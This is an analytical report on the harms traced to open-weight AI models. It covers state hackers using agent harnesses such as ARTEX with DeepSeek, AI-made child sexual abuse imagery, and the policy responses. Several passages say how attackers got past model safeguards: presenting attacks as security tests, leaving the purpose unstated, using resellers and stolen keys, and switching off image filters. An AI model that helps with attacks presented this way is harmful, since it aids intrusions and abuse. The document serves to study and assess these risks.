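Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike bases its statistics for the year to June 2026 on proprietary data, which outsiders can't check, and promotes its Falcon software on the same page. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, quotes an order that CrowdStrike recovered from one attack, in which the hacker told AI agents to look for computers without Falcon. The order may well be genuine, but it is also very good advertising for Falcon because it suggests that hackers avoid the software.

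These companies gain when attacks look frequent and new. They have less reason to care whether the attacker's model was open or closed, so they are probably more reliable on that point than on the size of the threat. Anthropic, however, does have a stake in whether the model was open or closed.

CrowdStrike (2026) counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. As worded, this count includes every attack by a group that uses AI, even attacks in which the group didn't use it. The count also doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

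### What investigators had traced by the end of 2025

In July 2023, the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot for sale on a criminal forum. Its maker said he had built it on GPT-J, an open model that had not been linked to any documented scams by that March. SlashNext got WormGPT to write a persuasive fraud email but didn't link the chatbot to any victims. The maker shut it down in August after the press identified him, and other sellers began using the name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks found that one later version ran on Mixtral, an open model, and another ran on xAI's Grok, which its seller accessed through xAI's service, evidently without needing open weights.

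The best-known military case is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it. Open weights clearly mattered to the project, since no American company would knowingly have let a Chinese army laboratory retrain its closed model, but they mattered less to the outcome. China had capable open models of its own by then, and nobody has shown that Chinese forces used ChatBIT.

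In July 2025, Ukraine's government computer-emergency team described LAMEHUG, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. It used Alibaba's open model Qwen to write commands, which it then ran on the victim's computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. The malware reached Qwen over the internet through Hugging Face instead of carrying its own copy, so Hugging Face could have cut off its access, and a hosted closed model with weak enough safeguards would have worked as well.

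A month later, the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and it had no victims. It used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose weights had been public for three weeks.

The most serious documented AI-run attack of 2025 used a closed model. In September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, into trying to break into roughly 30 organisations, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*. The same month, Lee (2025) reported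 in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* that suspected North Korean state hackers had used ChatGPT to forge a military identity document for an attack in South Korea.

People warned in 2023 about hackers using open models, but at the end of 2025 it was hard to name an attack using one that was as serious as the attack run through Claude. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic's logs made the Claude attack unusually visible.

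### DeepSeek becomes the usual choice

In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and malware development, according to NDTV. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs showing that the groups used DeepSeek and other open models. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits, and another used it to map a company's presence on the internet. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek.

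The doubling is hard to interpret because TeamT5 compared the groups with their own past, so new orders from Beijing or extra staff could explain part of the increase. Hackers had also automated some of this kind of work long before language models. The logs are firmer evidence because they show the groups using the model at several stages of their attacks, but they don't show how much it helped.

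Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers chose DeepSeek because it was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He added that Western models were in great demand but took much more effort to trick.

TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which is more powerful than DeepSeek's models, and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. Kimi K3's weights had been public for only a few weeks, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence. But if TeamT5 is right about the cost, the strongest open model at any given time may at first do less harm than a weaker, cheaper one.

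### Two hundred targets in eleven days

ARTEX, the tool behind the largest known attacks with an open model, is a harness rather than an AI model. This software gives a language model tools, records what it finds and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. A developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX in late July 2026 and described it as a tool for authorised security testing, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. Attackers were using it by August. iTnews reports that the developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but that copies and a commercial edition kept circulating.

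On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had run ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial language model. The campaign started on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence and semiconductor companies.

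Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that the attackers used DeepSeek for most of the work, along with a second model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important decisions. The agents did the rest, trying another approach when one failed.

In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's intelligence operations, said that human hackers typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The higher rate doesn't mean proportionally more successful hacking, since ARTEX works partly by trial and error, according to Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. Mandiant also found that ARTEX leaves hundreds of log entries behind.

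The agents also benefited from their victims' old mistakes. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave them keys from 2022 that the organisation had probably never replaced, which they used to read officials' mail. A skilled person could have done the same, but ARTEX made it easy to try such attacks on many organisations at once.

Greek officials have partly corroborated CrowdStrike's account. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority confirmed that a known Chinese hacking group had attacked the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. CrowdStrike's report didn't name the Greek body, so the two accounts may describe different attacks, though the details are similar.

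### Nine victims or 140

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had broken into nine organisations and installed a backdoor. It also saw the group trying passwords at 12 or more others. The day after CrowdStrike's report, Kapko put the number of compromised targets at about 140.

CrowdStrike supplied both figures. It told CyberScoop, Kapko's publication, that about 70% of the 200 targets, or about 140, either were confirmed victims or showed evidence of a successful intrusion that it rated with moderate confidence.

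At the nine organisations, CrowdStrike established what the intruders did inside. The figure of 140 also includes organisations that CrowdStrike thinks the intruders probably entered, whether or not they went further. Nine is almost certainly too low, because a security company sees little of a network where it has no software. The 140 could be too high if some of the evidence came from the agents' own transcripts, which may record successes that didn't happen. Kapko explained in the article how CrowdStrike had arrived at the figure, but the headline was simply that the group had compromised 140 targets.

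Even nine is more than the "few" successful breaches in the Claude campaign of 2025. But this doesn't show that open models are better for espionage, because Vapor Panda had a newer model, a purpose-built harness and about seven times as many targets.

### Other attackers with similar tools

The South Korean thefts were closer to what the senators had feared in 2023, because ordinary people were among the victims. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably one person in China who wanted money. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. The attacker ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small, cheap model, but also used GLM-5.3 and the closed Grok 4.6. The attacker used Claude to look for Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data.

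CrowdStrike expects tools like ARTEX to let small teams attack many targets at once, according to National Law Review. In one early example, a single thief robbed several financial companies within a few weeks.

Microsoft attributed another ARTEX attack to Storm-0940, a separate Chinese group that had broken into the backup service of the software company ConnectWise. In several cases the group went from choosing a target to having privileged access in less than three hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI later said that compromising ConnectWise's backup customers had given access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate client accounts).

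Google had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use ARTEX since late August. Rohit Nambiar, a Google analyst, called the activity in its report a "warning shot" from unskilled attackers trying out a new tool. He also said Google had no evidence of hacking without any human involvement. His description of the attackers as unskilled doesn't fit Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021 and considers sophisticated.

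Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The campaign's Chinese-speaking operators used a different open-source harness, CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand and waited two weeks before installing the agent, which then took three to four days to take over the administrators' accounts.

In September, Lee (2026) had argued in *Dark models* that AI makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Kaspersky's findings don't support the claim about detection. Its analysts saw familiar actions on the victims' computers and thought AI didn't yet pose fundamentally new problems for defenders. ARTEX also isn't stealthy, because it leaves its own name in files and accounts. The main difficulty is speed, because a security team that takes a day to respond to an alarm is too late to stop an attack that takes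 three hours.

CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month ended. Attacks probably did increase sharply, but analysts had also learned in early October what traces ARTEX leaves, so they would have caught a larger share.

In November, hackers took data from an unclassified system used by the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies. TechRadar, citing The New York Times, reports that the hackers' use of ARTEX was among the early signs pointing to China. Its use is weak evidence, because anyone can get a copy.

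### Would another model have served?

Open weights matter to an attack only if a hosted service would have stopped the attacker or charged too much. Nobody has established whether Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's hosted service or ran the weights elsewhere. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that the group cut its costs by running models on its own machines. If the group used DeepSeek's hosted service, open weights made no direct difference.

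The FBI examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. In an alert on 13 November, it attributed this to the models' abilities, their low price and a lack of visible safeguards when users presented an attack as a security test, all of which can also be true of a hosted service.

The last reason also suggests that attackers had little need for uncensored copies. CAISI had similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but helped when the user did not state the purpose. The thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face may have played no part in the largest attacks of 2026.

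Cost is probably a stronger argument that DeepSeek made a difference. In one of Vapor Panda's intrusions, the planning agents alone processed about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost $140 at a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, and $7,000 at $5 per million. If all 200 targets had needed as much, the totals would have been $28,000 and $1.4 million. Few lone thieves could pay $1.4 million, though a government could.

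Some attackers use AI services without paying for them. Amazon's decoy servers recorded ARTEX agents stealing the keys that companies use to pay for these services, then using those keys to fund further thefts. A thief with a stolen key can use even an expensive closed model for free until someone notices.

Attackers also used closed models for much of the same work in 2026, though they usually had to get past more obstacles. A group that TeamT5 calls Slime22 used Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems after posing as an engineer doing a security test. A company that sells hacking software asked ChatGPT for help decrypting messages taken from a Western think tank. Another suspected Chinese group used Claude Code through resellers. ARTEX can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its documentation.

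Some attackers combined open and commercial models. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who attacked government systems and other targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, using DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io had described a Chinese-speaking operator using the same pair in four countries, possibly in the same campaign. Hunt.io's second report, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), covers a separate campaign that also relied on commercial models.

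There is a little direct evidence of local use. The South Korean company Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, had used and experimented with models on its own machines, but those signs don't show how much the models contributed to its attacks.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Did open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | The seller's service | Little: a later version used Grok |
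| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama | The researchers' own systems | Yes, but other open models would have served |
| LAMEHUG, 2025 | Qwen | Hugging Face | Little: a lightly guarded closed model would have served |
| South Korean thefts, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not established | Perhaps, through price; closed models also helped |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Not established; possibly its own machines | Perhaps, through price and the lack of a cut-off |
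| Kimsuky | Local models | Its own machines | Unknown |

The reports show that attackers preferred DeepSeek in 2026 and that it helped them attack more organisations than they could have by hand, but not that keeping its weights secret would have prevented much of this. A cheap closed model with equally weak safeguards would probably have attracted the same users.

Open weights may still have mattered indirectly. Any company can host DeepSeek's models and compete for customers, which tends to lower the price, and the FBI gives price as one reason the models are popular. Nobody has measured this effect.

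Open weights would matter more if DeepSeek tried to stop the attacks. It didn't respond when reporters asked about TeamT5's findings, and none of the accounts mentions it banning ARTEX users. If DeepSeek banned them, they could connect ARTEX to another company's copy of the model or to one on their own server. Attackers also get around Anthropic's bans by using resellers and stolen keys, but the bans force them to keep finding new ways in.

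## Open image models and child sexual abuse material

Of all the warnings about open-weight models, the one about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) has arguably proved the most accurate. AI-made CSAM began to appear within a year of the first capable open image model. Attackers could probably have carried out many of the cyberattacks of 2026 without open weights, but it is much harder to say that AI-made CSAM would have appeared without them.

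### Two image generators of 2022

OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept it closed. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company filtered explicit images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests, checked the finished pictures and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later found ways past some of these measures, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

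Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model came with a licence that restricted its use and a filter that blocked explicit pictures, but anyone who downloaded it could switch the filter off. Stability AI had trained the model on largely unsorted images from the web, including pornography, so it could produce sexual images with the filter off.

Volunteers then built tools that made the model easier to use and let people adapt it to depict a particular person using a few photographs. Early misuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but with these tools anyone with pictures online could become a target, including children. Stability AI had no accounts to suspend and no record of what people were making.

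The two releases come close to a natural experiment, since the models appeared in the same year and could both make photorealistic pictures. But they differed in training data as well as openness, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered.

Before 2022, people made sexual fakes with Photoshop or face-swapping software, but this took skill or the results looked unconvincing. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the research, calls the arrival of open image models a "significant step-change" because people without technical expertise could now misuse them. Kapoor and colleagues had also found that open models added risk in this area, but had not found this for phishing or malware.

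### The warning of June 2023

The first detailed warning came from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, and Thorn, a child-protection non-profit. Their report, *Generative ML and CSAM*, drew on what hobbyists were doing with open image models. The hobbyists' adult images were improving so fast that, according to the report, pictures indistinguishable from photographs were "likely to be common in the very near future". People had already used the same models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

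This warning can be scored because it names a harm, a kind of model and a short period, and child-protection bodies could check the result. It was easier to get right than a forecast of a new harm, because the abuse had already begun. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and has it removed, had seen the first AI-made examples that spring.

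The warning had come true by October 2023, about four months later, when the IWF published a study of a single dark-web forum. Users had posted 20,254 AI-made images there in a month, according to The Decoder. Analysts examined 11,108 of these and judged 2,978 to be illegal in Britain, Munoz Aroca (2023) reports. Of the illegal images, 2,562 (86%) were realistic enough for British law to treat them as real photographs.

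The IWF chose to study a forum where offenders gather, so the study can't show how common such images were elsewhere. In *‘Worst nightmares’ come true*, the IWF said that offenders had built the faces and bodies of real victims into models to make new images of them. They had also made celebrities look like children and removed the clothes from ordinary photographs of children. The Decoder reports that users of such forums shared instructions for open-source models.

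### Abuse images in the training data

Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on images from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion web pictures and their captions. In December 2023, the Stanford group reported that the index included CSAM. The researchers had compared its entries with databases of hashes, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known image without anyone looking at it. They found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media.

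Before this finding, researchers had thought that image generators made abuse imagery only by combining adult pornography with innocent pictures of children (Fortune, 2023). The finding suggested that some models had also learned from photographs of real abuse.

It is unclear how much the suspected abuse images in the training data contributed to the problem. They made up fewer than one in a million entries, and a model trained on both pornography and pictures of children may not need them. Offenders could also retrain a model on abuse images they already had. A cleaner data set would have kept victims' pictures from being used, but the adult content probably did more to make the model useful to offenders.

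LAION withdrew its LAION-5B index and republished it in 2024, "cleaned" of the known abuse images, according to 404 Media (2024). This helped future developers but did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

### The IWF's counts, 2023 to 2026

The IWF also publishes yearly figures. In these figures, a "report" usually means a web page, which can hold one picture or hundreds. The table includes only material realistic enough to count as real under British law. The 2023 figure comes from an IWF annual report and excludes the forum study.

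| Period | Reports | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024 | 193 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | Not given | 6,310 | Not given |

Reports rose by 154% in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The combined number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of still images fell by about a third, and the whole increase came from video.

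In *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (January 2026), the IWF announced a "frightening" 26,362% rise in AI videos of child sexual abuse. The percentage is so large because the count started at only 13. The Japan Times reports that the IWF found two videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. The IWF found more than 2,000 in the following six months. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category.

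The IWF suggests that new open-source video models may have contributed to the rise. Several came out in 2025, and its analysts say offenders started using them immediately. The analysts also think some people who had been making still images switched to video, which would explain the decline in stills. The IWF doesn't record this systematically, so the claim is based on the analysts' experience.

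In October 2026, the IWF said it had found more still images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the new figure as 6,310. If the second half of 2026 is similar, the year's total will be well above 2024's, so offenders don't seem to have abandoned still images for long.

These figures depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists. They may also be too low, because the IWF labels an image as AI-made only if its source or its metadata (the technical details stored with a file) suggests so. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the IWF said of its 2024 figures that even trained analysts can't always tell the most convincing images from photographs. By 2026, some images looked deliberately imperfect, and analysts often recognised them as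 synthetic only because they knew the victim's face from older material.

AI-made pictures made up only 1% of the 449,298 child sexual abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. On these figures, it is an exaggeration to say that AI has flooded the internet with such images. But 1% is still thousands of illegal images, which count against the claim that the warnings came to nothing.

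Children's own reports offer a check that doesn't depend on where the IWF's analysts search. Report Remove, a British service, helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down, and since 2025 it has let them say if they think an image is fake. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 included at least one suspected fake. Some of the increase may come from more children knowing about the option, and a child can't always tell how someone made an image.

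### Which models people used

No police force or charity has published a full breakdown of the models behind illegal images. Kamachee and colleagues conclude from earlier research that a few open models, mainly early versions of Stable Diffusion, accounted for most sexual fakes after 2022. They made their own count for video in a paper first published in December 2025.

The researchers began with ten families of open video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month. They counted how often each family came up in searches of three ordinary and three adult Reddit forums, and on sites where people share altered models. For legal and ethical reasons, they used adult content as a stand-in for abusive content.

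Two model families dominated the adult forums. The first accounted for 46% of search results there and 24% in the ordinary forums, and the second for 40% and 16%. The second also accounted for 94% of the adult videos counted on the largest site for sharing altered models, but it had 91% of the ordinary videos too, so its lead there wasn't specific to sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues had no video figures from that site for the first family. The study is therefore good evidence that a few open models account for most of this activity, and weaker evidence that people pick them because they suit sexual content. It doesn't show which models offenders use to make CSAM, although they seem unlikely to avoid the most popular ones.

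Three Stable Diffusion models, all with open weights, offer a better test of whether a developer's choices matter. In November 2022, three months after the first release, Stability AI published version 2.0, for which it had filtered adult images out of the training data. Users complained that it was useless for sexual content, and many ignored it. The company appears to have gone back to unfiltered data for the successor it released in July 2023.

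Kamachee and colleagues counted altered models tagged as adult on the main sharing site. They found 37,075 based on the first version, 186 based on the filtered version 2.0 and 19,015 based on its successor. For every 100 ordinary altered models, there were 49 adult ones on the first version and 20 on version 2.0, a fall of about 60%. The number of adult models fell by more than 99%, largely because hardly anyone built on version 2.0 for any purpose. The researchers' ratios imply that it had about 900 ordinary altered models, against roughly 76,000 for the first version.

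The true effect probably lies between the two figures, since the filter was one reason people stayed away. Kamachee and colleagues also note that changes in the model's design or its users' tastes may have contributed. Even so, this is the clearest sign that a developer can publish weights without publishing a convenient tool for making sexual images. It agrees with the results on text models, where leaving material out of the training data worked better than trying to remove it afterwards.

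Not every filter works. The developer of the leading video model family on the main sharing site said in one sentence of its technical report that it had screened all its training data for inappropriate content. It gave no details and didn't answer the researchers' questions.

### What the American reports counted

The most widely quoted figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Congress set up to collect tips about child abuse. Technology companies send most of these tips through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives totals of 4,700 reports linked to AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

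This does not necessarily mean that AI-made abuse images rose twenty-two-fold in one year, though many people read the early figures that way. In July 2025, The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, under a headline saying that AI-generated images were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill cited the article.

Amazon made 380,000 of those 485,000 reports. According to a January 2026 Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon had scanned data it planned to use to train its AI models and reported every match with a known abuse image. It removed the images before training. The company said none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image.

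Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse at all. The company had set its scanner to flag even loose matches, and a spokesperson said this produced "a high percentage of false positives". The reports included neither the files nor any indication of their source, so the police could do nothing with them. Amazon told Engadget it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not contain enough information to act on.

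Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the reporting system, blamed both organisations. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, she pointed out that the reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box. Companies ticked it for a newly generated image, an old photograph in a training set, and a typed request that produced nothing. She called the resulting public misunderstanding "absolutely mindboggling".

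On 31 March 2026, NCMEC published a breakdown of the full year in *The Work Never Stops*. Most of the category figures are minimums, so they don't quite add up to 1.5 million.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Other finds in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users altering or working on an abuse file with an AI tool, without a text prompt | Over 145,000 |
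| Users trying to generate abuse imagery from an uploaded file and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | Over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats | Over 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

About three-quarters of the reports came from scanning training data. About 0.5% of the reports clearly involved someone generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery.

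Pfefferkorn, by contrast, understated the number when she concluded in January that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume". The later breakdown gives more than 180,000 reports, counting those about people who tried to make or alter abuse imagery with AI. Without Amazon's reports, the remaining total is still about six times that of 2024. It may be closer to eleven times, because the 2024 figure probably includes some or all of the roughly 31,000 reports that Amazon's AI division filed that year. Part of that growth must come from companies looking harder and from more people using AI.

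NCMEC's staff also label files themselves, and they identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that sent them in had marked only about 11,000. The staff's count is a better measure than the number of reports because a person has looked at the material, but it is small compared with the 61.8 million files the CyberTipline received in 2025 alone.

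These figures provide very little evidence about open weights. A company can report only what it sees on its own systems, so the 30,000 attempts to generate images were mostly made by people using hosted services. Someone who runs an open model at home appears in the statistics only if they share the result or the police find it. The reports show that many offenders try services where they can be caught, either because they don't realize this or because those services are easier to use.

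NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly targeted with AI-made abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. The number is low, but each case is an identified child, so arguments about reporting forms can't explain the count.

### Grok, a closed model with weak safeguards

A company can also let people misuse a closed model. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is available through xAI's own services, including the social network X. Unlike most of its competitors, xAI had chosen to let Grok produce sexual videos. In late December 2025, people began using Grok's image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. They made up to 7,751 an hour, according to figures cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

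In one hour, Grok's users made nearly as many sexualised images as the 8,029 AI-made images and videos that the IWF identified in all of 2025. The figures are not directly comparable, because Grok's covers sexualised images in general, while everything the IWF counted met the legal definition of child sexual abuse. Still, a popular hosted service can cause more harm in a day than many people running models at home, because its users need no equipment and can post the results at once.

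Kamachee and colleagues had examined Grok only a month earlier. It came up often in adult forums, but less often, relative to its general popularity, than the leading open video models. Their counts did not predict what happened next, which is a reason not to rely heavily on such counts as forecasts.

In January 2026, X restricted photo editing with Grok, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). xAI could have prevented the misuse but chose weak safeguards. After the outcry, it could still change the product for every user, which Stability AI could not do with the first version of Stable Diffusion.

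Many offenders use "nudify" apps, hosted services that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Customers need no more skill than Grok's users did. An analysis by the research company Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, found that 34 providers of synthetic sexual images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. The operators could monitor their users but don't want to. Many build their apps on open models, which they can use without a developer's permission, and no developer can cut them off.

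### Why images differ from text

By the end of 2025, investigators had traced little serious harm to uncensored text models. None of the four plausible explanations for this applies to image models.

Text models may have been too weak to help much with a serious attack, but image models were good enough to produce child sexual abuse material almost from the start, as the forum study showed fourteen months after Stable Diffusion came out. Unlike the largest text models, they could also run on computers many people have at home.

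Generating abuse imagery is a crime in itself, while fraud and terrorism take more than writing, which may not have been the hard part. An image that shows a real child harms that child even if nobody is deceived by it.

People who wanted sexual images in 2022 had a strong reason to choose an open model. The leading closed generator screened both requests and the images it produced, while an equally good open one did neither once users switched off its filter. Criminals who wanted text had less reason to choose an open model, because they could often get around a closed model's safeguards.

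Harm done with text models may have gone untraced. By contrast, charities and the police find some abuse images because offenders share them with one another. Images kept on a private computer go undetected, but enough circulate to show that the harm is real.

IWF analysts say that the people behind many of these images use powerful hardware and methods that take months to learn, so the most realistic material still takes effort. Other material now takes little. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a single application can now do what once took several separate tools and technical knowledge.

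Offenders often base AI-generated abuse images on real children, but images of invented children can also cause harm. Police who find a new image have to work out whether a real child needs rescuing, and synthetic images can hinder that search, according to Thorn's analysis for the Partnership on AI. Defendants can also claim that a genuine recording of abuse is AI-made. The IWF says that viewing the material can make people more likely to abuse a child in person, an effect that is much harder to measure.

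For these reasons, the record on images is poor evidence for or against warnings about biological weapons or cyberattacks. It shows that people will misuse an open model on a large scale when the output itself is what they want and they face no other obstacle. The closest case for text models is sexual conversation about children, and the IWF has found chatbot services that offer this alongside AI-made images.

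### What laws and platforms changed

Making or possessing a realistic AI-made abuse image was already a crime in Britain, because the law treated it like a photograph. In February 2025, the government proposed a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce such images. By October 2026, adapting or distributing such a model was illegal, and developing one carried a sentence of up to five years, Free Press Journal reports. This lets the police act against someone who has the model but has deleted the images.

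The offence targets models that people have altered for abuse. A general image model that can also be misused doesn't seem to fall under it, so the offence puts little pressure on companies like Stability AI. It is unsettled whether publishing such a model could ever be a crime. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) begins with an imagined arrest of people who had released one, and calls the legal question complex.

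The British government has also announced plans to ban nudify tools and to let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce abuse imagery. Companies don't have to run such tests themselves before releasing a model, or share the results. According to the IWF, AI-made abuse imagery was still legal in some EU member states in 2026. A directive that would criminalise it across the EU was under negotiation that March, when the charity published *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026).

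Companies that distribute open models made promises earlier. Stability AI, Hugging Face and Civitai, the largest site for sharing altered image models, are named on the cover of Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which recommends safeguards for developing, releasing and maintaining models. In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, after new regulations and pressure from its payment processors. The news site 404 Media called the ban a major blow to the trade in sexual fakes.

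Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face's rules forbade many of them, but that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The ban made the models harder to find for a while.

The IWF's figures kept rising throughout this period. They might have risen faster without these measures, and most of the new laws are too recent to judge. Europol reported that an operation in early 2025 led to dozens of arrests in an international online group that had hundreds of members and was devoted to AI-made abuse imagery.

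Kamachee and colleagues reject the common "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that new safeguards come too late because the models people have already downloaded will always be available. The rise of video supports them. In 2024 the open models already in circulation could produce thousands of illegal still images, but the IWF found only 13 videos. Thousands of videos appeared in 2025, when developers published better video models. If those developers had filtered their training data well, offenders would still have had the old image models, but making realistic video would have been considerably harder.

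Of the ten developers whose video models Kamachee and colleagues examined, only one described testing for sexual content in its technical report. Another said by email that it had done some filtering and testing but gave no details. None reported checking what its model could produce after someone had retrained it, although altered copies are the main source of misuse.

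## How developers and governments acted on the warnings

A company that has tested its own model usually knows more about it than its critics do, so its decision to publish the weights is some evidence of what it believed about the model's danger. But companies also publish weights to weaken a rival or win customers, and governments restrict technology to keep it from other countries.

### Meta opens up, then hesitates

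Six weeks after the senators complained about the LLaMA leak, Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Meta evidently didn't think the leak had done serious damage. The licence also protected Meta's business by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which affected almost no one except a few large rivals.

In an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that giving models away cost Meta little because its business didn't rely on selling access to them. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones. He argued that safety assessments should start with whether a model helps someone do more harm than a quick web search would. This marginal-risk argument was reasonable for the models of the time.

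A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He cited no test in which a Llama model had proved dangerous, though his caution resembled the warnings of 2023. Llama 4 had disappointed many users that spring, and Meta was spending heavily to hire researchers, which gave it good reasons to stop sharing their work. In 2026 Meta released both closed and open models. The record supports the view that Meta opened its models for commercial reasons, and its later caution was probably mainly commercial too.

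OpenAI moved toward open weights with gpt-oss. Competition seems to have prompted the change, since Sam Altman said days after DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In July he postponed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests, because weights can't be taken back once they are released.

### Europe, California and Washington

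The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats open models more leniently unless they are very large. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence doesn't have to supply most of the technical documentation that others must, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models, whether or not the weights are public, must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

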